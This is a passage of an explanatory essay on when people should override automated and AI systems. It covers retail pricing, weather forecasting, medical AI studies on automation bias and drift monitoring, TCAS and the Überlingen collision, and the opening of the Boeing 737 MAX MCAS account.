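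Zara's managers departed from the recommended price more often when stock was selling slowly. Before they had the system, they judged prices by how soon the clothes would run out, and many seem to have kept doing so. Unsold coats are easier to notice than the extra revenue from waiting another week before cutting the price. The system already had the stock figures, so the managers were not acting on information it lacked. Zara had set the goal of earning as much revenue as possible, but the managers were pursuing a different one.

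In countries where Zara owned the shops, managers were also more likely to depart from the recommendations when they had more prices to set. Franchise managers showed a weak tendency to rely more on the system in that situation.

Zara then changed what managers saw on the screen. Displaying the revenue measure that the system was designed to maximise had no significant effect on how often they followed its recommendations. Adding a reference point, so that they could tell whether a figure was good, raised the share of recommendations that franchise managers followed by 9.5 percentage points, from 46.4%. Revenue rose as well, though the study doesn't show that every departure from the recommendations was a mistake.

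### Weather forecasters and their models

Weather forecasters usually see the output of several models before they issue a forecast, so an official forecast is often a model's forecast with adjustments. Jeff Baars and Clifford Mass compared official American forecasts for 29 places in 2003 and 2004 with statistically corrected model forecasts. A simple average of three corrected models was at least as good as the official forecasts in nearly every place. The official forecasts compared best with the models on the first day ahead and when temperatures were far from normal.

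In 2014, David Novak and colleagues reported on two decades of forecasts by the US Weather Prediction Center. Its forecasters improved on the two main American models by 20% to 40%, and on the leading European model by 5% to 15%, in predicting at least an inch of rain the next day. Their changes to the statistical temperature guidance generally improved it most when the change was at least 8°F, which matches the finding that large adjustments to sales forecasts do better than small ones.

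But the forecasters did not beat the best available guidance, which combined many model runs and corrected them for known biases. Better software could therefore also provide much of what they had added to the cruder models. A weather service that compared its forecasters only with an uncorrected model would overestimate how much their judgment contributes.

In 2025, forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center began using an experimental AI model from Google DeepMind. According to preliminary figures, the model predicted the paths of that year's Atlantic storms more accurately than the official forecasts did. Its average error five days ahead was about 165 nautical miles, compared with about 360 for the main American physics-based model.

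The official forecast is hard to beat because the people who write it can see the AI's prediction and combine it with others. On these figures, they would have predicted storms' paths better by copying the AI. But they could not have known in advance which model would be most accurate that year, and a season of 13 storms is a small sample. Hurricane forecasters also avoid large changes from one forecast to the next, which could confuse people deciding whether to evacuate, and this may make their forecasts less accurate.

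### Signs of a useful adjustment

New information is the best-supported sign that an adjustment will help, as it did for the merchants with new products and the grocery planners with local knowledge. But planners seem to make adjustments much more often than they have such information.

The direction of an adjustment is also a well-supported sign of its reliability in sales forecasting, where downward adjustments have been more reliable than upward ones across many companies. Optimism is the likely reason, but nobody has proved it. If it is the reason, people should be most suspicious of adjustments towards the result they want. Extending this beyond sales is conjecture, but for the cost of a building project, the suspect adjustments would be the downward ones.

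An adjustment's size is a weaker guide to its value than it first appears. Fildes and colleagues tested a rule that cancelled the smaller half of all adjustments, using later data from the same companies. At the manufacturers, the average error rose from 42.5% to 45.1% for upward adjustments and from 29.8% to 36.0% for downward ones, because many of the small changes had been in the right direction. Skipping small adjustments can save planners' time, but it is not a way to improve accuracy. Enlarging an adjustment to make it more credible isn't either, since a large adjustment helps only if the evidence supports a large one.

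The value of recording the reason for an adjustment is mostly conjecture. In a survey described by Fildes and Goodwin, 69% of companies claimed to record why they adjusted forecasts, but none of the four companies the researchers observed did so effectively. Having to give a reason might discourage changes based on noise. A record would also let a company check whether "promotion" or "lost customer" was usually a good reason, and how far sales had moved in similar cases. The agent tested by Liao and colleagues keeps such a record automatically.

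Scoring past adjustments helps if a company uses the scores to correct later ones. When Fildes and colleagues cut every upward adjustment at the manufacturers in half, the average error fell from 42.5% to 38.1%. A correction based on each company's past adjustments reduced it to 32.9%, about the same as the software's 32.3%. Halving the downward adjustments raised the average error from 29.8% to 49.3%, because planners had usually not lowered those forecasts far enough. In the 2025 analysis, correcting for past bias also improved accuracy. *A Planner-centric Approach to Judgmental Forecasting* (Van Hove, 2024) describes research by Brau and colleagues in which a machine that corrected people's adjustments in this way beat ordinary adjustment in the laboratory and in most field tests.

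It is less clear that planners improve just by seeing their scores, and the people in Lim and O'Connor's experiment did not. Either use of scoring requires a company to keep the software's original forecast after someone changes it. *Phorecaster365* (2026), a design for drug-sales forecasting, keeps every version and subtracts the error after an adjustment from the error before it, so a positive score means the adjustment helped. If the software predicts sales of 600 units, a planner raises this to 650, and 640 sell, the error falls from 40 to 10 and the adjustment scores 30.

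## Noticing errors while relying on the system

Being allowed to override a system doesn't help someone who doesn't notice its errors. A sales planner who adjusts a forecast has at least looked at it and found a reason to doubt it. But an emergency doctor may read the system's mistaken "no clot" result, see nothing odd and send the patient home.

### Why people miss a system's errors

Automation bias can make a doctor act on a wrong recommendation without looking at the scan herself, or do nothing because the system raised no alarm.

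Even if she does look, the system's answer can affect what she sees. Psychologists call this anchoring, the tendency of a first figure or answer to pull later judgments towards it. After reading "no clot", she may search the scan for signs that the lung is healthy and dismiss a faint shadow she would otherwise have investigated.

People also find it hard to keep watching for something that seldom happens. In the 1940s, Mackworth found that radar operators missed more signals as time passed. *Underload on the Road*, a study of partly automated driving, reports that most of this decline in detection comes in the first 15 minutes, and that it is more likely when signals are rare and the task demands little. Both conditions are present when a person supervises a good autopilot.

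People are more likely to miss errors when a machine is reliable. According to *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem*, operators of systems that fail once in 10 million hours tend to underestimate the chance of a failure. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* reports an experiment in which people caught more failures when the automation was less reliable, though never as many as when they did the task by hand. Supervisors can also lose track of what the machine is doing. *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance* notes that they may then struggle to find the source of a failure and choose the right response, even when they know something has gone wrong.

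Some of this loss of vigilance is reasonable. A check is worth making if

chance of an error × chance that the check catches it × harm avoided > cost of the check

When a system's error rate falls from 10% to 1%, each check prevents a tenth as much harm, so a busy doctor should spend less time checking. Suppose she catches 80% of the errors of a system that is wrong in 10% of cases, but only 40% of the errors of one that is wrong in 1%. In 1,000 cases, she will miss 20 errors with the worse system and 6 with the better one, so her patients are safer with the better system. But if a fault raises either system's error rate to 30%, then until she changes her habits she will miss 60 errors in 1,000 cases with the worse system and 180 with the better one.

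In an experiment by Fysh and Bindemann, participants decided whether two photographs showed the same person, with help from an AI. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) reports that after a round in which the AI made no errors, participants relied on it more and made more mistakes when it was later wrong.

### Forty heart sounds and a failing system

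In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested whether doctors would notice a system breaking down. Their 48 participants were 18 final-year medical students, 19 doctors in their first years of practice and 11 experienced physicians. Each person listened to 40 recorded heart sounds and classified them as normal or abnormal, with an AI recommendation for each. The researchers told participants that the AI had been 96% accurate when its developers validated it, but had edited its recommendations so that they got steadily worse.

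| Recordings | System right | False alarms | Missed abnormalities | Expected disagreements |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1–10 | 9 | 1 | 0 | 2.6 |
| 11–20 | 6 | 3 | 1 | 4.4 |
| 21–30 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 5.0 |
| 31–40 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 8.0 |

(The last column is an illustration. It assumes a listener who is right 80% of the time alone and whose errors are unrelated to the system's.)

For the last ten recordings, the researchers also showed participants an on-screen picture of a different sound from the one they heard.

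Participants classified 81% of the first ten recordings correctly and 58% of the last ten. In the first block, they did worse than the system, which was right 90% of the time. In the later blocks, they did better than the system but worse than people did without it. The unaided results come from half the participants, who gave an answer before seeing the system's. Those answers did not become significantly less accurate during the session, so tiredness and harder recordings are unlikely to explain the drop.

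Only 6 of the 48 participants (12.5%) mentioned afterwards that the system had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 18 (37.5%) said they had noticed a decline.

In the final block, every recommendation was wrong, so participants could answer correctly only by overriding the system. They rejected its answer about 58% of the time, but few concluded that it was failing. Anyone who had concluded this could have ignored the system and been as accurate as they were without it.

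Nobody told participants the right answers, so they could notice that they disagreed with the system more often but not which side was wrong. Many seem to have doubted themselves. On five-point scales, average confidence in their own classifications fell from 3.39 to 3.04, while trust in the system fell from 3.40 to 3.03. Among those who answered first, confidence in their unaided answers fell faster than trust in the system, although those answers were as good as before. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96% led people to question their own judgment before the system's.

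More than a third of the sample were students, and nearly half had no professional experience, although experience made no difference to the results. The failure was also artificial, since real systems rarely go from 90% to 0% accuracy in 40 cases, and a system that gets every yes-or-no question wrong is more unusual than one that guesses. The study can't separate the effect of the mismatched pictures from that of the wrong recommendations. Participants couldn't examine a patient or read a medical history, either of which might have exposed the fault. But they also had no time pressure or other duties, and a real malfunction could be harder to spot.

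### Wrong advice in other experiments

Several larger or more realistic studies have also found that doctors follow wrong advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, by Qazi and colleagues, reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan in 2025. All had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half the physicians, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

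Physicians given error-free AI advice scored 84.9% for their diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those given flawed advice. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. The flawed advice was wrong in three of the six cases. If it did no harm in the other three, it lowered scores by about 28 points in the cases where it was wrong. Using the AI was optional, but NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants used it. The trial had no group working without AI, so it can't show whether physicians with flawed advice did worse than they would have alone.

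An earlier study by Jabbour and colleagues (2023) did include a baseline without AI. *From model failure to system harm* (Sebin and Karaman Sebin, 2026) reports that systematically biased AI predictions lowered the diagnostic accuracy of the study's 457 clinicians by 11.3 percentage points. *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* (AuntMinnieEurope) gives the resulting accuracy as 61.7%, which implies about 73% without AI.

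In those studies, participants did not learn the right answers during the task. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) gave physicians that information and found that the physicians made little use of it. In the first of two experiments, 105 physicians decided whether to give 60 fictitious patients a new drug for an invented disease. An AI had labelled half the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as less sensitive. The labels were meaningless, because 70% of treated patients and 20% of untreated patients recovered in both groups. After each decision, the physicians immediately saw whether the patient recovered.

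They gave the drug to 89% of the patients labelled highly sensitive and 56% of the others. Afterwards, they rated its effectiveness at 69.5 out of 100 for the first group and 51 for the second. The correct rating for both groups was 50, the difference between 70% and 20%.

By following the labels, the physicians made them look accurate. At those treatment rates, about 65% of the patients labelled highly sensitive would recover, compared with 48% of the others, only because more of them received the drug. To detect this, a physician would have to compare the two groups separately among treated and untreated patients. But on average, only three of the 30 patients labelled highly sensitive went untreated, so there was little to compare. A person who usually follows a system can end up with few cases that would reveal its errors.

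In the second experiment, with 118 physicians, the drug had no effect. In both groups, 70% of patients recovered with or without it, so the correct effectiveness rating was zero. The physicians still rated it at 67.6 for patients labelled highly sensitive and 47.2 for the others.

The 223 participants in the two experiments were online volunteers who said they were physicians. They knew nothing about the disease and did not know whether anyone had validated the AI, so some deference was reasonable at first, but less so as results accumulated.

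Evidence from practice is more mixed. Sebin and Karaman Sebin describe 16 primary-care clinics in Kenya where reviewers found actively harmful recommendations from a language model in 115 of 1,469 visits. Clinicians kept out fewer than half of these recommendations, and 67 appeared in the final notes. In a later trial with 9,691 patients, treatment failure did not differ significantly, and reviewers attributed no serious harm to the system.

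*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) describes a trial in which the AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 readings. In 12 of those 120, adopting the AI's error did harm. Those 12 were 0.2% of all readings but a tenth of the AI's errors. If the AI had been wrong in 30% of readings and pathologists had adopted its errors at the same rate, 3% of readings would have been harmed.

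Some professionals barely respond to a system. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment at a selective American university that showed admissions officers a score for each applicant. For 19,545 applications, the researchers randomly chose which of two equally accurate models supplied the score. The models put more than 70% of applicants in different tenths of the ranking, but seeing the more favourable score did not meaningfully raise an applicant's chance of admission. Giving the scores little weight protected the officers from arbitrary ones, but it would also have limited any benefit from good ones. This was a reasonable way to use the scores, because the university had introduced them to help officers decide where to direct their attention.

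### Judging before seeing the answer

The obvious defence against anchoring is to make people commit to an answer before they see the system's. This is a form of cognitive forcing, which Buçinca and colleagues found in 2021 could reduce over-reliance. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes newer evidence that both lay people and physicians deferred more to an AI when they saw its suggestion before forming their own view.

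The heart-sound study tested the remedy directly by having half the participants answer before they saw the AI's answer. Overall, they did no better than the others. In the last block they did worse, with 52% right compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. Anchoring can't explain that result, because these participants had already recorded their own answers. Those answers were right more often than their final ones, but participants gave some of them up for a recommendation that was always wrong. Answering first may protect a person's initial judgment, but they still have to decide who is right when a trusted system disagrees.

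Other results suggest that whether the person or the system judges first matters less than advocates of a particular order hoped. *AI Consilium* (2026) reports a randomised trial by Everett and colleagues in which AI improved physicians' diagnoses whether it gave the first opinion or the second. In an earlier experiment on predicting whether defendants would break their release terms, people did best when they made a prediction before seeing an algorithm's. But Noti and Chen (2023), in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, found that when a person's first prediction was better than the algorithm's, seeing the algorithm's prediction made the person's worse 32% of the time.

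Answering first is still useful for keeping a record of disagreements, though it takes extra time on every case.

### Explanations and citations

An explanation helps a person catch an error only if the system's wrong answers come with noticeably worse explanations than its right ones. Sometimes they do. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies and found two in which clinicians trusted an AI less after it explained incorrect advice, and three others in which explanations made clinicians more likely to do badly when the AI was wrong. Among the 13 studies that measured the effect of explanations on performance, five found an improvement, six no effect and two a decline. In Jabbour's study, adding explanations to the biased predictions raised accuracy only from 61.7% to 63.9%,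 a difference that could be due to chance.

Citations can also persuade people whether or not the system's answer is right. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered medical questions alone and then with a language model, and their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. When a physician had been wrong and the model was right, the physician adopted its answer 34% of the time without a supporting citation and 77% of the time with one. When the physician had been right and the model was wrong, the physician resisted its answer 92% of the time without a citation and 35% with one.

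So a supporting citation went with a gain of 43 points when the model was right and a loss of 57 points when it was wrong. If one of the two is right in every disagreement, and the model is right in a share *q* of them, citations help when

0.43 × *q* > 0.57 × (1 − *q*)

which means *q* must be above 57%. The hospital's system is right in 80 of 100 disagreements with the doctor. At these rates, citations would lead to about 34 more corrected errors and 11 more spoiled answers. During a malfunction, the balance could easily reverse. The calculation treats the citations as the cause of the change, which is uncertain because the physicians themselves judged whether a source supported the answer. Some may have seen support because they already found the answer convincing.

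### Displayed uncertainty and stated accuracy

Warnings about particular answers have worked better, though the evidence is limited. Jackson and colleagues found only two studies in which clinicians saw how certain an AI was. In one, the clinicians' diagnoses improved overall but got worse when the AI reported high certainty.

In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 physicians trained in using AI six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT. Three of the recommendations contained planted errors. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each recommendation, a coloured traffic light and the average rating from three language models of different families. Physicians who saw these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

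The trial can't separate the effects of the two cues, but the traffic light probably produced most of the effect, because the benchmark score was the same for every case. The planted errors may have made the traffic light look more useful than it would be in practice, because the researchers put them into one model's advice and three other models had no reason to share them. When models trained on similar material make the same natural mistake, the light could be green even though the advice is wrong.

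Kokje and colleagues tested the effect of stated accuracy alone. In their experiment, 94 participants judged whether pairs of photographs showed the same person. An AI that was right about 93% of the time advised them on three-quarters of the pairs. The researchers described this same AI as 95% accurate, 70% accurate or of unknown accuracy, and participants believed these were different systems.

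When the AI was wrong, the odds that a participant answered correctly were about 44% higher with the "70%" label than with the "95%" label. When the AI was right, those odds were 17% lower. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the labels. The lower figure made people more sceptical of all the AI's advice without helping them tell good advice from bad. A stated accuracy can therefore correct someone who relies on a system too much or too little overall, but it can mislead if nobody updates it, as with the 96% in the heart-sound study.

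### Training, and withholding some advice

General training in AI has not been enough to protect people from its errors. The physicians in both of Qazi's trials had received such training, but flawed advice still lowered their scores in the first trial. That trial had no untrained group, so the training may have helped somewhat. Jackson and colleagues found few studies of how knowledge of AI affects clinicians' decisions, and in those studies it either had no effect or made the decisions worse.

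None of these studies gave people practice with the typical errors of the system they would use. Such practice is more promising in principle. The amateur who beat a superhuman Go program knew one weakness and how to recognise it, and a doctor could similarly study 50 scans that her system had misread. But this practice covers only errors that someone has already found, so it would offer less protection against a new malfunction.

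Another approach is to let software decide when people should see an algorithm's advice. In an experiment by Noti and Chen, 1,096 online participants each predicted whether 50 defendants would break their release terms. Participants made their own prediction first. In one group, a second program then estimated whether the algorithm's prediction was likely to be better than the participant's, and showed the algorithm's prediction only if so, which happened in 37% of cases.

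| | Average score (1 is perfect) | Advice accepted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No advice | 0.719 | – |
| Advice every time | 0.770 | 31% |
| Advice at random times | 0.755 | 68% |
| Advice when likely to help | 0.781 | 74% |

People made slightly better predictions with selective advice than with constant advice, and the algorithm alone scored about 0.80. Part of the benefit seems to come from showing advice less often, since people were far more likely to accept advice when they did not see it every time, even if its timing was random.

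That makes withholding risky during a malfunction. The second program learned from past cases when the algorithm was likely to be right. If the algorithm breaks down in a new way, the second program may keep displaying the algorithm's answers, and people may be especially inclined to accept them.

### Loss of skill

A doctor has to be able to read scans to notice when the system misreads one. If she stops reading them herself because the system does it, she may lose the skill she needs to check its work.

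The most direct evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for growths that could become cancer. AI can mark suspected growths on the screen. A 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues compared procedures done without AI at four Polish centres before and after they introduced such a system. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, reports that 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma, a potentially precancerous growth, in 28.4% of 795 procedures before and 22.4% of 648 procedures after. The fall was 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

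The study compared two three-month periods and had no control group. Different patients or seasonal changes could account for some of the drop, and three months is a short time to lose a skill built up over years. The doctors may instead have got used to the AI's help and paid less attention when it was off.

A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 procedures in three phases:

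| Procedures with a growth of at least 5 mm | Before AI | With AI | After removing AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors found more growths while they had the AI. After the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, neither group's results differed significantly between the first phase and the last. For experienced doctors, the odds of finding a growth in the last phase were 0.93 times those in the first (confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). The Polish estimate of 0.69 is below that interval, so a loss that large looks unlikely in Norway, although the two studies counted different kinds of growth.

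Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI for some patients when the researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Any loss may therefore be temporary. The experienced Norwegian doctors also gained nothing from the AI, which suggests that they never came to depend on it. In a three-year study that Pedersen and colleagues cite, Okumura and colleagues found that unaided detection rates did not fall after AI was introduced. But over such a long period, ordinary improvement with practice could hide a loss.

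In all of these studies, the tool points things out while the doctor keeps looking at the same screen. A system that reads the scan and reports "no clot" leaves the doctor with much less practice and could affect her skill more. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that requiring people to give their own answer first may help preserve skills, even though it did not improve accuracy in their study. A hospital could limit the extra work by requiring this for only a sample of cases.

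### Detecting drift across many cases

A system's performance can also decline gradually, which researchers call drift. The patient population may change, a new scanner may produce slightly different images, or a software update may alter the system's behaviour. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite a model used across the US Veterans Health Administration whose false alarms increased over time. They also report that 44.9% of the AI devices for radiology in one analysis had received software updates after approval, so the version a doctor uses may differ from the one whose results were published.

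One doctor sees too few cases to notice drift easily. Suppose the emergency system's accuracy falls from 90% to 80%. Among 20 patients, she should expect four errors instead of two. But a system that is still 90% accurate will make four or more errors in 20 cases about 13% of the time, so even if she learned every diagnosis, she couldn't be confident that anything had changed. Across 1,000 patients, the hospital would expect 200 errors instead of 100. Chance usually moves that count by about 10 in either direction, so the change would be unmistakable.

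The hospital may not even need the final diagnoses, which can take weeks to arrive. When the system worked normally, it and the doctor disagreed about 100 patients in 1,000. If the extra errors fall at random among the cases it used to get right, about 91 of them will be cases where it used to agree with a correct doctor. Another 9 will be cases where the doctor was wrong, and the two will now share the mistake. The number of disagreements therefore rises to

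100 + 91 − 9 = 182

The doctor was right in 20 of the original 100 disagreements, but she is now right in about 111 of the 182, or 61%. A 10-point drop in the system's accuracy has made her own judgment the better default. In her own 20 patients, however, she would notice only a rise from two disagreements to three or four, and like the participants in the heart-sound study, she might blame herself. If every doctor in the hospital starts disagreeing with the system more often in the same week, the system is much more likely to be the cause.

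This method works only if doctors record their answers before they see the system's. If they anchor on its output, they will agree with its errors and the number of disagreements will stay flat. A rise in disagreements could also come from new doctors or a change in patients, so it is a reason to investigate rather than proof of a fault.

A central team can also watch for missing data, a sudden change in the share of scans the system flags, or different error rates among groups of patients. Schlicker and colleagues argue that hospitals and developers are better placed to do this than physicians treating patients under time pressure. Sebin and Karaman Sebin recommend choosing in advance the level at which a hospital will restrict the system, return to an earlier version or switch it off. They acknowledge that there is little evidence so far that such procedures reduce harm to patients.

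Central monitoring also misses some errors. A fault that affects 5 patients in 1,000 will barely change the average, and a scan filed under the wrong name may not show up in the statistics at all, though the doctor could notice it at the bedside. When the team does find a decline, it has to tell the doctors quickly. Kokje's results suggest that a lower stated accuracy would make them reject more of the system's wrong answers, but also some right ones. That is worthwhile once the system is wrong in most disagreements.

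## When there are only seconds to decide

The emergency doctor can order another test, and her hospital can study thousands of cases before it changes its rules. But the pilots of two aircraft on a collision course may have half a minute left when a warning system tells them what to do. If an air traffic controller tells them something different, they have no time to find out which instruction is better, so someone has to decide beforehand which one they should follow.

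Both crews also have to follow the same rule, because two choices that are each sensible can still cause a collision. Drivers avoid this problem by all keeping to the same side of the road, and it hardly matters which side.

### How TCAS coordinates two aircraft

Airliners carry a Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which works independently of controllers on the ground. According to BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), an official German accident report, TCAS sends radio queries to nearby aircraft, whose transponders reply with their altitude. It uses the time each reply takes to calculate the aircraft's distance, and every second it updates the time left until the closest approach.

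Above 20,000 feet, TCAS announces "traffic, traffic" 48 seconds before the projected closest approach to another aircraft, so that the crew can look for it. If the two aircraft are still going to pass too close when 35 seconds remain, TCAS issues a "resolution advisory", such as "climb, climb". When both aircraft have TCAS, the units coordinate so that one crew hears "climb" and the other "descend". ACAS II Bulletin (2016), which uses the regulators' name for such systems, gives a range of 15 to 35 seconds for these advisories.

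A pilot who responds promptly to a climb or descend advisory can move the aircraft about 710 feet up or down in 35 seconds. The advisory calls for a vertical speed of 1,500 feet per minute, or 25 feet per second. The standard assumption is that pilots react within 5 seconds and then accelerate at a quarter of gravity, about 8 feet per second squared. They reach the required speed after another 25 ÷ 8 = 3.1 seconds, having moved about 39 feet, and cover 672 feet in the remaining 26.9 seconds.

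If both aircraft start at the same height, their vertical separation when their paths cross depends on what both crews do:

| | Second crew descends as advised | Second crew stays level |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First crew climbs as advised | 1,420 feet | 710 feet |
| First crew stays level | 710 feet | 0 |
| First crew descends | 0 | 710 feet |

If the second crew is obeying TCAS, the first crew would do better to ignore its own advisory completely than to move in the opposite direction.

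### The Überlingen collision

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner was carrying 69 people from Moscow to Barcelona. A Boeing 757 cargo aircraft with two pilots was flying from Bergamo to Brussels. Both were at 36,000 feet over southern Germany, on paths that crossed at right angles.

A controller in Zurich was responsible for both aircraft. He was working at two desks while a colleague rested, and a late arrival at another airport was taking up most of his attention. Because of maintenance work, his screen did not display the alert that would have warned him roughly two and a half minutes before the collision. Controllers in Karlsruhe saw the danger and tried to phone him eleven times without getting through.

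BFU reconstructed the last minute from the flight recorders and radio recordings:

| Seconds before collision | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 50 | TCAS announces "traffic, traffic" in both aircraft |
| 43 | The controller tells the Tupolev crew to descend quickly |
| 36 | TCAS tells the Tupolev crew to climb and the Boeing crew to descend |
| 29 | The controller repeats his instruction to the Tupolev crew |
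| 22 | TCAS tells the Boeing crew to descend faster |
| 13 | The Boeing crew reports its descent, but the controller does not notice the message |
| 8 | TCAS tells the Tupolev crew to climb faster |

Both aircraft descended at nearly the same rate and collided at 34,890 feet. All 71 people died.

The Tupolev crew knew that their instructions from TCAS and the controller conflicted. A copilot with no official duties on the flight pointed out that the TCAS instruction was to climb. The instructor in command answered that the controller was guiding them down. The controller had spoken first, and he evidently knew about the other aircraft. But he then told the crew that the other aircraft was ahead to their right, when it was to their left. The BFU believes the crew would have followed the TCAS instruction if the controller had not already told them to descend, and considers the instructor's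 decision understandable from his point of view.

The controller's plan could have worked. The Tupolev descended about 1,100 feet before the collision, so it would have passed safely below the Boeing if the Boeing had stayed at its assigned height. The TCAS plan would have worked too. The aircraft collided because one crew followed the controller and the other followed TCAS. The controller did not know what advisories TCAS had given the crews, and the instructor may not have realised that the Boeing's crew would receive the opposite advisory.

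The rules in force were unclear. One international document warned against manoeuvring opposite to an advisory, while another left pilots free to use their "best judgement and full authority". The Tupolev's manual prohibited opposite manoeuvres but also described air traffic control as the most important protection against collisions. Its pilots had taken a TCAS course with no simulator practice.

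### The new rule and how well pilots follow it

In October 2002, BFU recommended that the International Civil Aviation Organization, a United Nations agency, require pilots to follow TCAS advisories whatever a controller says. According to the guide *ACAS*, current international procedures require this unless following the advisory would endanger the aircraft. CAA's *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)* contains the same requirement in British law. ACAS Bulletin explains that pilots must obey the controller until TCAS issues an advisory. A crew therefore never has to weigh the controller's instructions against the advisory.

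Pilots have good reasons to put TCAS first. FlightGlobal reports that it updates faster and more accurately than a controller's radar, and that pilots who think they can see the other aircraft may be looking at the wrong one. EASA (2013), the European Union's aviation safety agency, warned in a bulletin that crews could read some manuals as permission to disregard an advisory because of what they saw.

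Many pilots still don't respond as the rule requires. Michalski and Drozdowski's *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs* (2022) used a year of European radar data to examine 1,176 advisories that lasted at least eight seconds. The summary article, Drozdowski and Michalski's *Assessment of Pilot Compliance with TCAS RA*, reports that pilots followed only 38% of them. In another 58%, pilots either did not follow the advisory or flew in the opposite direction. Estimates of how often pilots did the opposite range from up to 22% for climb and descend advisories, in FlightGlobal, to 34% for all advisories, in IFATCA's reminder to pilots and controllers, *TCAS Needs Your Help!*

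The 38% figure probably makes pilots' compliance look worse than it was. The strictest test checked an aircraft's vertical speed eight seconds after the advisory, but a pilot who responds exactly as the standard assumes needs 8.1 seconds to reach the required speed from level flight. When measured at 12 seconds, compliance was markedly better, although pilots still flew almost a third of advisories incorrectly. In a 2017 survey, pilots' own reports suggested they failed to follow only about 11% of advisories.

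Michalski and Drozdowski found that correct responses increased the vertical distance between aircraft at their closest point, and incorrect ones reduced it. They did not investigate why pilots failed to comply. Lack of practice may be one reason, since *TCAS RA Survey* reports that training covers some of the more demanding advisories only about 30% of the time. Airbus offers a function that links TCAS to the autopilot and helps crews fly advisories accurately.

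TCAS is less useful near the ground, where it withholds some advisories because a descent could be dangerous. The pilots' union ALPA (2026) cites the January 2025 collision near Washington National Airport as evidence that pilots need better traffic information well before the last few seconds. In 2026 the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) recommended studying whether a newer system could issue advisories at lower altitudes.

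### When to always follow

TCAS can be wrong, for example if the other aircraft's transponder reports the wrong altitude. Requiring pilots to always follow it stops them from correcting such errors, but also from rejecting good advisories.

Let *q* be the share of advisories that are wrong. Suppose pilots who are free to choose would recognise and correct a share *c* of the wrong ones in time, but would mistakenly reject a share *f* of the right ones. If both kinds of mistake are equally harmful, always following is better when

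(1 − *q*) × *f* > *q* × *c*

Assume that one advisory in 1,000 is wrong and that pilots would catch half of the wrong ones. Always following advisories is then better if pilots would otherwise reject more than about one good advisory in 2,000. These numbers are invented, but the radar study suggests that real pilots mishandle good advisories far more often than that.

Time pressure strengthens the case for the rule, because pilots who stop to think lose some of their 35 seconds even if they decide to comply. Coordination strengthens it too, because the other crew is moving on the assumption that they will comply. *ATC Avoiding Instructions Opposite to TCAS RA* warns that a pilot who climbs when told to descend completely negates the system's logic. The rule's exception covers dangers the crew can identify without judging the other aircraft's path, such as a warning that they are about to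 hit the ground.

### The Boeing 737 MAX accidents

The same rule would have been disastrous for the crews of two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft. Boeing had added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to improve the aircraft's handling when its nose was high. NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) explains that MCAS worked when pilots were flying manually with the flaps retracted. If either of two sensors indicated that the wing was meeting the air at too steep an angle, MCAS tilted the horizontal part of the tail to push the nose down, an adjustment called trim. Pilots could stop or reverse it with switches on the control wheel, but if the sensor reading stayed high, MCAS pushed the nose down again five seconds later.

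Three crews faced a faulty sensor:

| | Lion Air, 28 October 2018 | Lion Air 610, 29 October 2018 | Ethiopian Airlines 302, 10 March 2019 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Left sensor compared with right | About 20° higher | About 20° higher | About 59° higher |
| Pilots' use of the cutout switches | Off, on, then off for good | None | Off, then apparently on again |
| Outcome | Landed | All 189 people died | All 157 people died |

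The first two flights used the same aircraft. On both, the captain's control column started shaking at take-off, a warning that the aircraft is close to stalling. The two pilots' instruments showed different speeds and altitudes. None of the warnings was about MCAS, which Boeing had left out of the pilots' manuals. But the pilots could feel the column getting heavier and see a wheel beside them turning as the trim moved.

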